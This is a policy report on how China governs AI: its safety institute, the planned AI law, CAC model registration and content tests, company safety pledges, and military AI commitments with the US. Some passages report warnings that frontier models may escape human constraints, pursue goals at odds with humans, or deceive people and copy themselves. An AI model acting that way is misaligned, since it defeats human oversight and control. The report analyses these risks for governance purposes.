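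### The contest over an AI safety institute

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park in England. These are government bodies that test advanced models and study dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. China took part in the summit but had no such institute.

Some of China's best-known AI experts wanted an AI safety agreement. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had the highest standing among them. He is the only winner in China of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, and Xi wrote him a public letter of praise in 2024. Yao also helped organise meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists signed joint warnings about AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

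Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, had better access to the bureaucracy. He advises the State Council and chaired the MOST committee that called for AI to stay under human control in its 2021 ethical norms. He was also the main author of a paper, published by several Chinese institutions, that described AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, brought diplomatic experience. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks and signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

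Singer and colleagues call these experts policy entrepreneurs, Mertha's term for the people who influenced China's dam disputes. Unlike the dam campaigners, the AI experts already had official positions or close ties to the government, and they didn't need to mobilise the public. They used meetings with foreign scientists to make AI safety respectable at home, and official advisory roles to take the idea to the government.

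Supporters of a Chinese AI safety institute also had a deadline, because the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes in November 2024. According to Sheehan, foreign experts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Supporters could now present the institute as a way to avoid exclusion, which would appeal to officials who doubted that AI was dangerous.

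Several groups then tried to become China's national institute. In June 2024 Zeng announced a Chinese AI Safety Network, and he later led an institute for the city of Beijing. Another institute appeared in Shanghai, and several websites claimed to represent the national one. Sheehan was told that government agencies also competed to own the national institute, but he doesn't say which agencies. There was no official announcement in November.

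The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 during an AI summit in Paris. It brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which let the government avoid choosing one over the others. Sheehan and others heard that the association is under the NDRC, but it isn't formally part of the government.

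The China AI Safety and Development Association's main job is to represent China abroad. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research team or budget, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees and about £50 million a year. The association's website was only in English, and its Chinese name puts development before safety. Some members tested models, but the association didn't, and it couldn't require developers to submit models for testing.

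Rivalry between agencies could explain this weak design, which required none of them to give anything up. But Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions. If so, it had little reason to create a powerful testing body, and the experts may have got as much as it was willing to give.

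The influence of the association's experts on the leadership is hard to measure. In April 2025, two months after the association launched, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the experts may have influenced this language. But the Party had already called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024, so the association can't have been the original source of the idea.

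### The proposed AI law

An AI law could settle which agency is responsible for what. In June 2023 the State Council said it would prepare a draft to submit to the National People's Congress, and it listed the draft in its work plans for 2023 and 2024. In its 2025 plan, it dropped the draft and promised only to advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025).

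Zhang Linghan argued that the change didn't make the law less important. She said Beijing wanted to coordinate a general AI law with narrower laws on subjects such as data and algorithms, and that other bills had passed after dropping out of work plans. The Carnegie Endowment links the delay to the turn towards growth after ChatGPT. Both explanations could be right, but Zhang's would fit almost any delay.

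In 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies, although later rules can build on it.

In 2026, officials began to promise faster progress on AI legislation. In March, the justice minister, He Rong, pledged to speed up research and legislation on AI. The legislature was more cautious in its own report, where it mentioned only strengthening "legislative research". In May, the State Council put faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). An NDRC spokesman, Jiang Yi, said on 31 July that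 the government would speed up the AI law, according to the technology news site TMTPost.

On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would move faster on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. He said it would also introduce laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life of an AI system. China still had no national AI law, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), and Legal 500 had found no official draft.

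The NDRC's prominence fits its role as coordinator but doesn't prove that it is writing the law. Wang spoke at a press conference about new sources of economic growth, which the NDRC would naturally host. The Justice Ministry also has the law on its agenda, and the CAC has the most practical experience regulating AI.

China's current five-year plan gives some indication of what the law might look like. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, it calls for "trigger-based regulation", in which innovation goes ahead and regulators intervene when concrete risks appear. That could work well for a faulty medical chatbot, which a regulator can take offline, but it would work poorly for a model that could cause serious harm as soon as its developer released it.

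### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, published an unusually strong warning about AI. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage 11 days later, which suggests that the editors were comfortable with it.

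*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. TC260's framework had already covered loss of control, but few people outside the technical agencies would read a list of AI risks, while officials across the country read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks. An official who wants stricter testing can now quote a Party journal in support.

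The essay is weaker evidence about what leaders would agree to. It may express the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slower AI development. It supports "red lines" and human control, but also room for companies to experiment. It argues that each country should choose its own way of regulating AI. It also says that export controls by unnamed countries have destroyed the trust needed to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment.

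The essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Those projects might build trust, but they wouldn't reduce the danger it describes. The essay is therefore some evidence that Chinese leaders would take part in serious talks about loss of control over AI, but it doesn't show that they would accept limits on their own developers.

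### Whether rivalry has held back safety measures

There is no clear public case of one Chinese agency blocking another's measure against extreme AI risks. This is weak evidence that it never happens, because outsiders would seldom hear of a proposal that failed in private. The nearest case is the safety institute, where competition may have helped to prevent a stronger body, though the government's limited ambitions explain that result at least as well.

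Rivalry has probably caused some delay. The debate over the institute lasted for months, and China missed the network's first meeting in November 2024. The AI law has gone more than three years without a public draft, but the main cause seems to be the leadership's uncertainty about how much control the industry could bear. When the leaders wanted the generative AI rules quickly, seven agencies agreed on them in three months.

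The clearest effect is that the agencies' work overlaps. TC260 has a framework of AI risks, MIIT's industry alliance has company commitments, SAMR has its international guideline, and the NDRC has promised new safety standards. The Foreign Ministry leads AI diplomacy, but LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) reports that the NDRC also published an international action plan in July 2026 that includes cooperation on AI safety. These measures don't necessarily contradict each other, and several agencies working on the same risk may notice more than one would. The danger is that each agency will assume another is responsible for the hardest task, such as stopping the release of an unsafe model.

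Sheehan observed in 2023 that ministries had not yet spent decades defending their positions on AI, which left more room for open debate than in older fields. That room is shrinking as agencies build up budgets, standards and companies that depend on them. An AI law that named one agency to judge frontier models and gave it the power to stop a release would leave the agencies much less to bargain over. If the law assigned the job to the "relevant departments", a common phrase in Chinese legislation, the agencies would have to settle among themselves which of them was responsible after China had signed an agreement.

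## How China's domestic AI rules work in practice

China has no general AI law, but since 2023 companies have had to register chatbots and other generative AI services before offering them to the public, and regulators test many of the models before release. China would probably rely on the same offices and companies to keep a promise to another country about testing, so this system is the closest evidence of what it could carry out.

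### How a company registers a chatbot

A company usually has to register twice, filing its algorithms with the CAC in Beijing and its generative AI service with the CAC's office in its province (Yin, Deng and colleagues 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*).

The CAC introduced the algorithm filing in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. Companies had to file within ten working days after launch, so the procedure recorded algorithms already in use. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a study for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the filing as still largely a formality. The study was written under the pseudonym Bit Wise and draws on official documents and 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers.

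The second filing is much harder. It applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities", which in practice means nearly any chatbot or image generator that the public can use. The company submits its user agreement, its instructions to data labelers, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own safety tests. It also gives the provincial office accounts to question the model before launch. If officials don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times.

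The lawyers disagreed about what the provincial offices do. Some said the offices test models themselves, and others said they only forward documents to Beijing. Some also said the CAC pays outside agencies to run the tests. All these accounts could be true if practice differs between provinces. One lawyer said that practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

Scholars also disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register with local CAC offices, while Sheehan argued that regulators in effect license models by withholding acceptance until they are satisfied. Bit Wise found that regulators do get access before launch and can keep a model off the market, which supports Sheehan's view. The difference matters for an AI safety agreement because licensing lets a government stop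 a dangerous model, while registration only lets it know that the model exists.

Regulators publish only the successful filings, so it is hard to know how often they have used this power. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 models and that about 45 percent of them were registered. But research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

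Companies that build an application on someone else's registered model only need to register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and do not need a national filing. The application must display the model's name and registration number, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services, September to October 2026*. The table combines that notice with earlier counts from the Carnegie Endowment and from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

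| Period | New services with a national filing | New applications with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling to keep up and was thinking of reserving the thorough review for high-risk models. The CAC may have sped up since then by hiring more testers or by testing each model less carefully, or companies may have learned what it wants. Keeping a promise to test frontier models would require only a few reviews a year, but each would take far more skill.

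### What the tests measure

Companies prepare for the review using a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which SAMR and the Standardization Administration of China issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and answers too inaccurate for sensitive uses such as medicine.

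The suggested test has at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. Those first 17 risks cover political or otherwise banned content and discrimination, so at least 850 questions are about these subjects. A model passes if at least 90 percent of the sampled answers show none of the 31 risks.

Developers also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should not refuse. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. A company therefore can't satisfy the regulator by making its chatbot avoid every question about China.

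The standard is officially voluntary, and developers run these tests themselves. Regulators then run their own tests, which may be stricter. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, cites advice from NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase said that provincial offices often demanded higher scores than the standard, which was then a draft. It recommended preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and refusing at least 97 percent of forbidden ones, although the draft asked for 95 percent. Because NetEase sells help with compliance, it has a reason to make the process sound demanding.

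Regulators can check a model's answers much more easily than its training data. The standard calls for developers to sample each data source and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". Several lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing data and respecting copyright were hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker said companies could hide data that broke the rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre that translated the final standard, also doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its developers compete fiercely and release models quickly.

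By contrast, the Party's leaders clearly want political content controlled, the CAC has long experience of controlling it, and an official can check a model's compliance by typing a question. Developers update their keyword lists every week and their test questions every month. The Carnegie Endowment reports that specialised CAC teams have audited how models answer politically sensitive questions. Carnegie suggests that the rising number of approvals reflects the government's confidence that it can control what models say.

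### Why the tests say little about dangerous abilities

None of the 31 risks covers models that help users build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or that escape human control. The closest are promoting terrorism and endangering national security, which the standard treats as kinds of content. In a technical document published in February 2024, TC260 told developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malicious software or help to make biological or chemical weapons, but gave no details on how to test for this. The drafters dropped the passage from the version of the standard they published three months later and left it out of the final text.

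Adding the missing risks to the list would not be enough, because the pass mark suits problems where regulators can tolerate occasional mistakes. A chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, while a post on social media can reach millions. The Carnegie Endowment thinks this may be one reason regulators have relaxed somewhat. But if a model gave usable instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten, a determined user could get them by asking repeatedly.

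The method is also too simple. Bit Wise points out that the standard's tests consist of questions and answers and do not require testers to try to trick the model. To find out whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers would need to give it tools and a target network and let it work for hours. They would also need to test it without its usual filters, because someone who stole the model or a customer who modified it could remove them.

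Some dangerous models fall outside the system. The 2023 rules cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and business uses that do not serve the public directly, so a company could use a powerful model for its own research without registering it. The standard calls for a company to repeat its safety assessment internally after an important update, but Bit Wise found little guidance in the draft on which updates are important. A developer could register a modest model and later make it much more capable.

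Still, regulators already have several powers that a testing agreement would need. They can demand access to a model before launch, send it back to the developer repeatedly and keep it off the market. The CAC could add a test of cyberattack ability to this procedure without creating a new agency. But it would need a suitable test, people to run it, and a rule that applies before developers start using a model internally.

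### What happens to companies that don't comply

The CAC enforces its AI rules partly through months-long campaigns. The targets of one that began in April 2025 included face-swapping tools and unregistered AI services. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that regulators in Shanghai had taken down about 2,700 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users.

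The CAC started another campaign in April 2026 that again targeted unregistered models, so the first campaign had evidently not solved the problem. By July, regulators across the country had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, according to Xinhua's *Cyberspace Regulator Advances First Stage of Campaign Against AI Misuse* (2026). That number also includes products with missing labels or weak content filters, so it doesn't show how many were unregistered. Regulators could probably take down most of these products quickly, since they were already online.

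Fines are less common than warnings and summonses. In 2025, local CAC offices summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, warned 1,646 and fined 521, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These figures cover all internet enforcement, not only AI.

Regulators also act against large companies. In April 2026 local regulators acted against three ByteDance products, the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the image and video generator Dreamina, for breaking the rules on labelling AI content. China Daily reported that the regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the employees responsible. In June, Shanghai's office fined the travel company Ctrip, which is based there, 10 million yuan for illegally sending personal data abroad, according to DLA Piper's *China's data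 regulator means business* (2026). The case did not involve AI, and the fine was small for a company that size, but it shows that a local office will sometimes punish an important local employer.

### Framework 2.0 and the Cybersecurity Law

The AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, five months after the content standard, covers loss of human control. Chinese standard-setters were therefore still interested in the dangers they had left out of the standard. But the framework is only guidance, so it does not require developers to pass any test.

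TC260's choice of subjects for more specific standards shows what it considers urgent or easy. At the end of 2025, the CAC and TC260 were planning rules and guides on AI services that imitate people, servers sold with a model installed, and AI chips, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. The rules on humanlike services were in force by July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2026), and the CAC accepted a filing for one such service that autumn. The CAC can therefore turn a plan into a working requirement in less than a year when the subject is close to its usual work, but it has not yet done this with tests for dangerous abilities.

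The Cybersecurity Law has more force than the framework or the standard. Its new AI article took effect on 1 January 2026. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the amendments as adding "dedicated AI compliance provisions" and extending the law's reach outside China. However, the AI article itself gives companies no detailed duties.

Regulators do use the wider law against AI companies. They cited it in the ByteDance cases and, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*, when officials in Chongqing punished four AI providers. None of these cases appears to have involved a dangerous capability. The new article may matter for an AI agreement mainly because the CAC could cite it as the legal basis for a more demanding rule, without waiting for the general AI law.

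China also has reporting rules that could help with an incident channel. In September 2025 the CAC told network operators how to classify and report cybersecurity incidents, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). A hospital would probably have to report an AI agent breaking into its computers, but a developer that discovered in a private test that its model could do this probably would not, because no incident had happened. A report from the developer would be more useful to a foreign government, since there would still be time to act.

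### What companies have promised

Companies have promised more than the regulators require. In December 2024, 17 of them (16 by the Carnegie Endowment's count) signed commitments that closely follow those that developers from several countries made at a summit in Seoul that May. The Seoul signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks and to hold back a model if they could not reduce those risks enough.

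In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association reissued the Chinese commitments at a conference in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation in the new version, but DeepSeek was no longer among the signatories. DeepSeek may have had many reasons for not signing, but its absence shows how weak a voluntary promise is, because one of the most important developers could leave without penalty.

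By the autumn of 2025, none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and compliance was patchy in other countries too. Too few Chinese companies had signed to conclude that they break their promises more than others do. But a foreign government could not treat a Chinese company's signature as evidence that the company was testing its models for severe risks.

The best published tests came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks and an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models. Chinese researchers had previously done little on strategic deception or on the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, testing software that Britain's AI safety institute had developed. AI Frontiers considered this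 a significant step but judged Chinese work on AI safety still far less mature than American or British work.

These tests matter for an agreement because they show that some Chinese experts can already use methods foreign testers would recognise. But the laboratory can't block another developer's release, and the developer doesn't have to change anything in response to a published evaluation.

The safety measures that regulators cited as good examples in July 2026 mostly dealt with problems other than frontier safety. Xinhua reported that DeepSeek was screening its training data for malicious samples and that the developer Zhipu was checking for users who change the meaning of a conversation over several turns. MiniMax came closest to frontier safety by blocking users who tried to write viruses or phishing software. This reduces misuse, but it doesn't measure how much harm the model could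 do if the filter failed.

Stronger political control may make companies less willing to act first on safety. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many Chinese developers used to have wide freedom to set their own frontier safety policies. Now that the Party is giving them more attention, they may hesitate to depart from what they think it wants. If the leaders made preventing dangerous AI abilities a priority, the same caution would encourage companies to test for them.

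### Cities that promote and supervise AI

Local governments help supervise AI companies and also compete to attract them. Between 2013 and 2018, Chinese governments created an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year, and the 2017 AI plan directed some of this money towards AI. The funds reached inland regions that private investors had mostly ignored. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, set a target of building an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. When private investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in early 2025, local governments and state companies, many of them deep in debt, pushed ahead with projects using DeepSeek's models.

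In 2026, Shanghai offered companies vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Notice on Applications for 2026 AI Subsidies* (2026). The city also runs a platform to coordinate the supply of computing power. In July 2026, Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations to promote their AI industries, while Wuhan proposed support for AI agents and devices.

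In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 registration records up to November 2025. She found that private companies, rather than the state, were driving development, and that local governments were using money to compete for AI companies, which influenced where they clustered. This makes an agreement harder to enforce than if Beijing owned the developers and could give them orders.

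Registration has become part of the competition. In January 2026 the Beijing Municipal Government advertised in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026) that the city had registered more than 200 models, about 30 percent of the national total. The next month the city said that one-to-one guidance had reduced the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Guidance can speed up a review without weakening it if companies arrive better prepared, but a city that counts registrations as an achievement also has a reason to want every model to pass.

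These incentives have so far shown little sign of weakening control of political content. Provincial offices reportedly asked for higher scores than the standard requires, and regulators in Shanghai found several generative AI platforms that had skipped their mandatory assessments, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. This is probably because local officials have more to lose from a chatbot that insults the Party than from a launch that is a few weeks late. Nobody currently checks models for dangerous abilities, so an official who let such a model through would face no similar risk unless Beijing created one.

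The subsidies would be a bigger problem for a limit on training, because a city would be paying for the computing power it was supposed to restrict. But a city could also enforce safety rules by withholding subsidies from companies that break them. Shanghai already requires applicants to be operating lawfully, and it could also require them to pass a safety test.

### A few developers and thousands of applications

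Like China's factories, most of its AI industry is scattered across many companies rather than concentrated in a few laboratories. In the first half of 2026, 55,000 new generative AI companies opened, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*. No regulator could inspect them all closely, but few are likely to train frontier models, and many can build on a model that somebody else has registered.

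Regulators can also use large companies to supervise small ones. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei began checking apps in its store for registration and labels. These checks help find unregistered chatbots with little effort from regulators, but they would not cover a model that its developer used internally or published for anyone to download.

Regulators can easily reach the developers themselves, and a few conversations with them could achieve what would take thousands of visits to factories. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax all helped to draft the content standard, so the authorities have already brought many of the main companies together on a technical question. In September 2026 regulators told the operators of four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie, to inspect their own services and get better at blocking content harmful to children, according to Yangcheng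 Pai's *Regulator Presses Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Other Models to Make Corrections* (2026).

Regulators asked the four operators to inspect themselves but took many smaller products offline. Companies that help draft a standard can also argue for tests they know they will pass.

DeepSeek shows how closely the state can control a single developer when it wants to. In 2025 officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports because they had access to information that the government might treat as a state secret. But the officials were trying to protect DeepSeek's technology and keep its staff in China, which they could do without knowing whether its models are safe.

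## The armed forces and limits on military AI

None of the agencies that register and test Chinese chatbots has authority over the armed forces. If China promised to limit AI in weapons, the CAC could not write the rules and provincial officials could not enforce them. The orders would have to come from the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

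### A separate chain of command

The Party's Central Military Commission (CMC) decides strategy, controls senior appointments and commands the forces through its joint staff and five regional commands. The constitution also provides for a state commission of the same name, but the same people sit on both. Under the Party's "chairman responsibility system", Xi has the final say on every important military question.

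China's Ministry of National Defense is part of the State Council and commands no troops. It mainly deals with foreign militaries and the press, and its *Transcript of the November 2026 Regular Press Conference* (2026) records that even this event took place at a Central Military Commission office. The Chinese defense minister can therefore promise much less than the American defense secretary, who ranks directly below the president in the chain of command.

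The Foreign Ministry leads China's AI diplomacy, but it can't give the PLA orders or demand to see its weapons programmes. Party commissions on foreign affairs and national security bring diplomats and officers together. If they disagree, only Xi has authority over both, because he has been the only civilian on the Central Military Commission since he took charge of it in 2012. The premier, who runs the State Council, has no seat. A military commitment therefore needs the consent of fewer people than a rule on chatbots, but the diplomats who negotiate it may be unable to find out whether the PLA is keeping it.

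### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. The White House said that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary included the same point. The White House added that both leaders wanted to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible way.

The United States, Britain and France had already made similar nuclear commitments in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The statement was new for China, but it was probably not a deep commitment in Downs and colleagues' sense. China's leaders have always kept tight control of nuclear weapons, and there is no public sign that they planned to let a machine decide when to use them.

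The statement covers the decision itself but not the information behind it. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, China is working towards the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before an enemy's warheads land. If AI software mistook a satellite launch for an attack, a human would still make the decision, but would have only minutes to judge whether the software was right. The statement also has no definitions or means of checking compliance.

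Beijing and Washington could have renewed their 2024 commitment on 19 November 2026, when Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. It affirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. But none of the four points in Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), mentions AI or human control. The omission doesn't cancel the 2024 statement, but Russia has still not joined it.

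### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met separately in Shenzhen that day. In a television interview the next day, US Treasury secretary Bessent described their understanding on military AI in three different ways, according to AsiaOne. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human.

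These versions would allow very different things. If a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a port and the drones choose their own targets, each choice of target breaks the broadest version of the promise. The commander has still kept the last version, because a human started the operation. A single armed drone on patrol might not count as a "major" action at all. It is also unclear whether the understanding covers cyberattacks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

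The name of the technology is also a problem. Bessent spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a future system far more capable than people, and a promise about such systems would not cover any weapon in use today. China's Foreign Ministry said in September that it respected the American term and that countries could keep discussing the subject and look for consensus, according to the state broadcaster CCTV.

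China's account of the meeting is much more general. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither this account nor Xinhua's longer Chinese version mentions military decisions. Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua's report of those talks, so he could repeat the phrase in Shenzhen without making a new promise.

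A week after the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked China's Ministry of National Defense whether China would welcome a visit by the American defense secretary. The spokesman, Senior Colonel Chen Xi, did not answer directly. The ministry quotes him as saying that China would work with the United States to carry out the presidents' "important consensus", but he did not mention AI or explain what the consensus required of the PLA.

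Beijing has therefore publicly endorsed human control of AI in general, but it has not publicly confirmed the military promise that Bessent described. Xi may have made the promise in private, since summaries of such meetings leave out a lot. The Trump administration had a reason to present a vague exchange as an achievement, and Beijing had a reason not to publish a limit on its own forces. But in 2024 China published the nuclear commitment in nearly the same words as the White House, so its silence in 2026 is some evidence that the two sides had not agreed on a text.

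It is also unclear whether anyone from the PLA took part. The Chinese summary names four officials who attended: Cai Qi, who chairs the cyberspace commission; the foreign minister, Wang Yi; Vice Premier He Lifeng; and Huang Kunming, the Party secretary of Guangdong. None is a military officer, though the list ends with "and others".

China's earlier diplomacy suggests how it might define the promise. In 2018 it said at UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using them. But its definition covered only weapons that were lethal, acted without any human control throughout a mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon. If the PLA used a similarly narrow definition for the Shenzhen understanding, it could comply without changing any of its plans.

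### Whether civilian leaders knew

Some foreign observers doubt that China's civilian leaders always know what the PLA is doing. On 11 January 2007 a Chinese missile destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. Other governments asked for an explanation, but the Foreign Ministry did not publicly confirm the test until 23 January. Stephen Hadley, the US national security adviser, suggested that China's top leaders might not have known the details. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the PLA had probably not consulted the Foreign Ministry.

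Exactly four years after the satellite test, the J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight while US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was in Beijing. Gates asked President Hu Jintao about it a few hours later, and American officials thought Hu and the other civilians in the room looked surprised. Hu said the flight was unrelated to the visit. Gates told reporters he believed him, but he also spoke of signs of a "disconnect" between China's military and civilian leaders.

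A similar question came up under Xi. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US government said it was spying, while the Chinese government called it a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. Biden later said Xi had not known where the balloon was.

The silence may have been deliberate in some of these cases. China rarely discusses its weapons, and a foreign ministry that knows nothing can't reveal anything. A leader who appears surprised can send a threatening signal without taking responsibility for it. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis, who interviewed people in China about the satellite test, concluded that the leadership had approved it as the next step in a long technical programme. The PLA had already tested the missile at least twice, and the United States had been watching. Photographs of the J-20 on a runway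 had been online for about two weeks before it flew, so Hu must have known a flight was close, even if nobody had told him the date.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "civilians" as one group. There is fairly good evidence that the Foreign Ministry did not know about the satellite test in time, but the PLA may simply have kept a secret from diplomats, as armed forces often do. The evidence that Hu did not know is much weaker, and he was chairman of the CMC. If commanders had defied him, he would probably have punished someone, and no punishment became public. But he could have punished them quietly, or ignored the matter to avoid embarrassment.

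On either reading, a foreign government should be careful about relying on the Foreign Ministry's word about a military AI system, because the ministry's diplomats could sincerely deny that the system exists.

### Who would answer the telephone

A promise about military AI would matter most in an emergency, such as an armed drone crossing a border because of a software error. The two governments would then have to talk within minutes, but they have often failed to do so even within hours.

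China and the United States set up a hotline between their presidents in 1998. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on Hainan without permission. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but Chinese officials did not meet him until about 12 hours after the collision. Some American analysts later suspected that the People's Liberation Army had given China's leaders a false account of who caused the collision.

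The two defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. To use it, one side has to request a call, which the other can refuse. After the balloon incident in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, had complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room.

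These failures had different causes. In 2001 the officials Prueher could reach probably had no authority to speak until the leaders had agreed on a position. In 2023 Beijing chose not to talk. It had also cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. Chinese officials have compared crisis arrangements to seat belts that encourage speeding, because they think such arrangements make American forces more willing to operate close to China.

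Military contacts were much better in late 2026. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, although the Chinese statement gave few details. The Defense Ministry said officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstandings. Later that month, other officers met in Shanghai to review how well the two forces had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air.

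These meetings may help officers get to know each other, but both sides agreed to them in advance during a friendly period, so they do not show that anyone would answer an unexpected call during a dispute over Taiwan. Even an officer who answered would probably need permission from the CMC to admit that a Chinese system had failed, and the CMC might need to ask Xi. The separate channel for AI incidents could have the same weakness if civilian officials ran it and had to get their information from the PLA.

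### The purges and Xi's personal control

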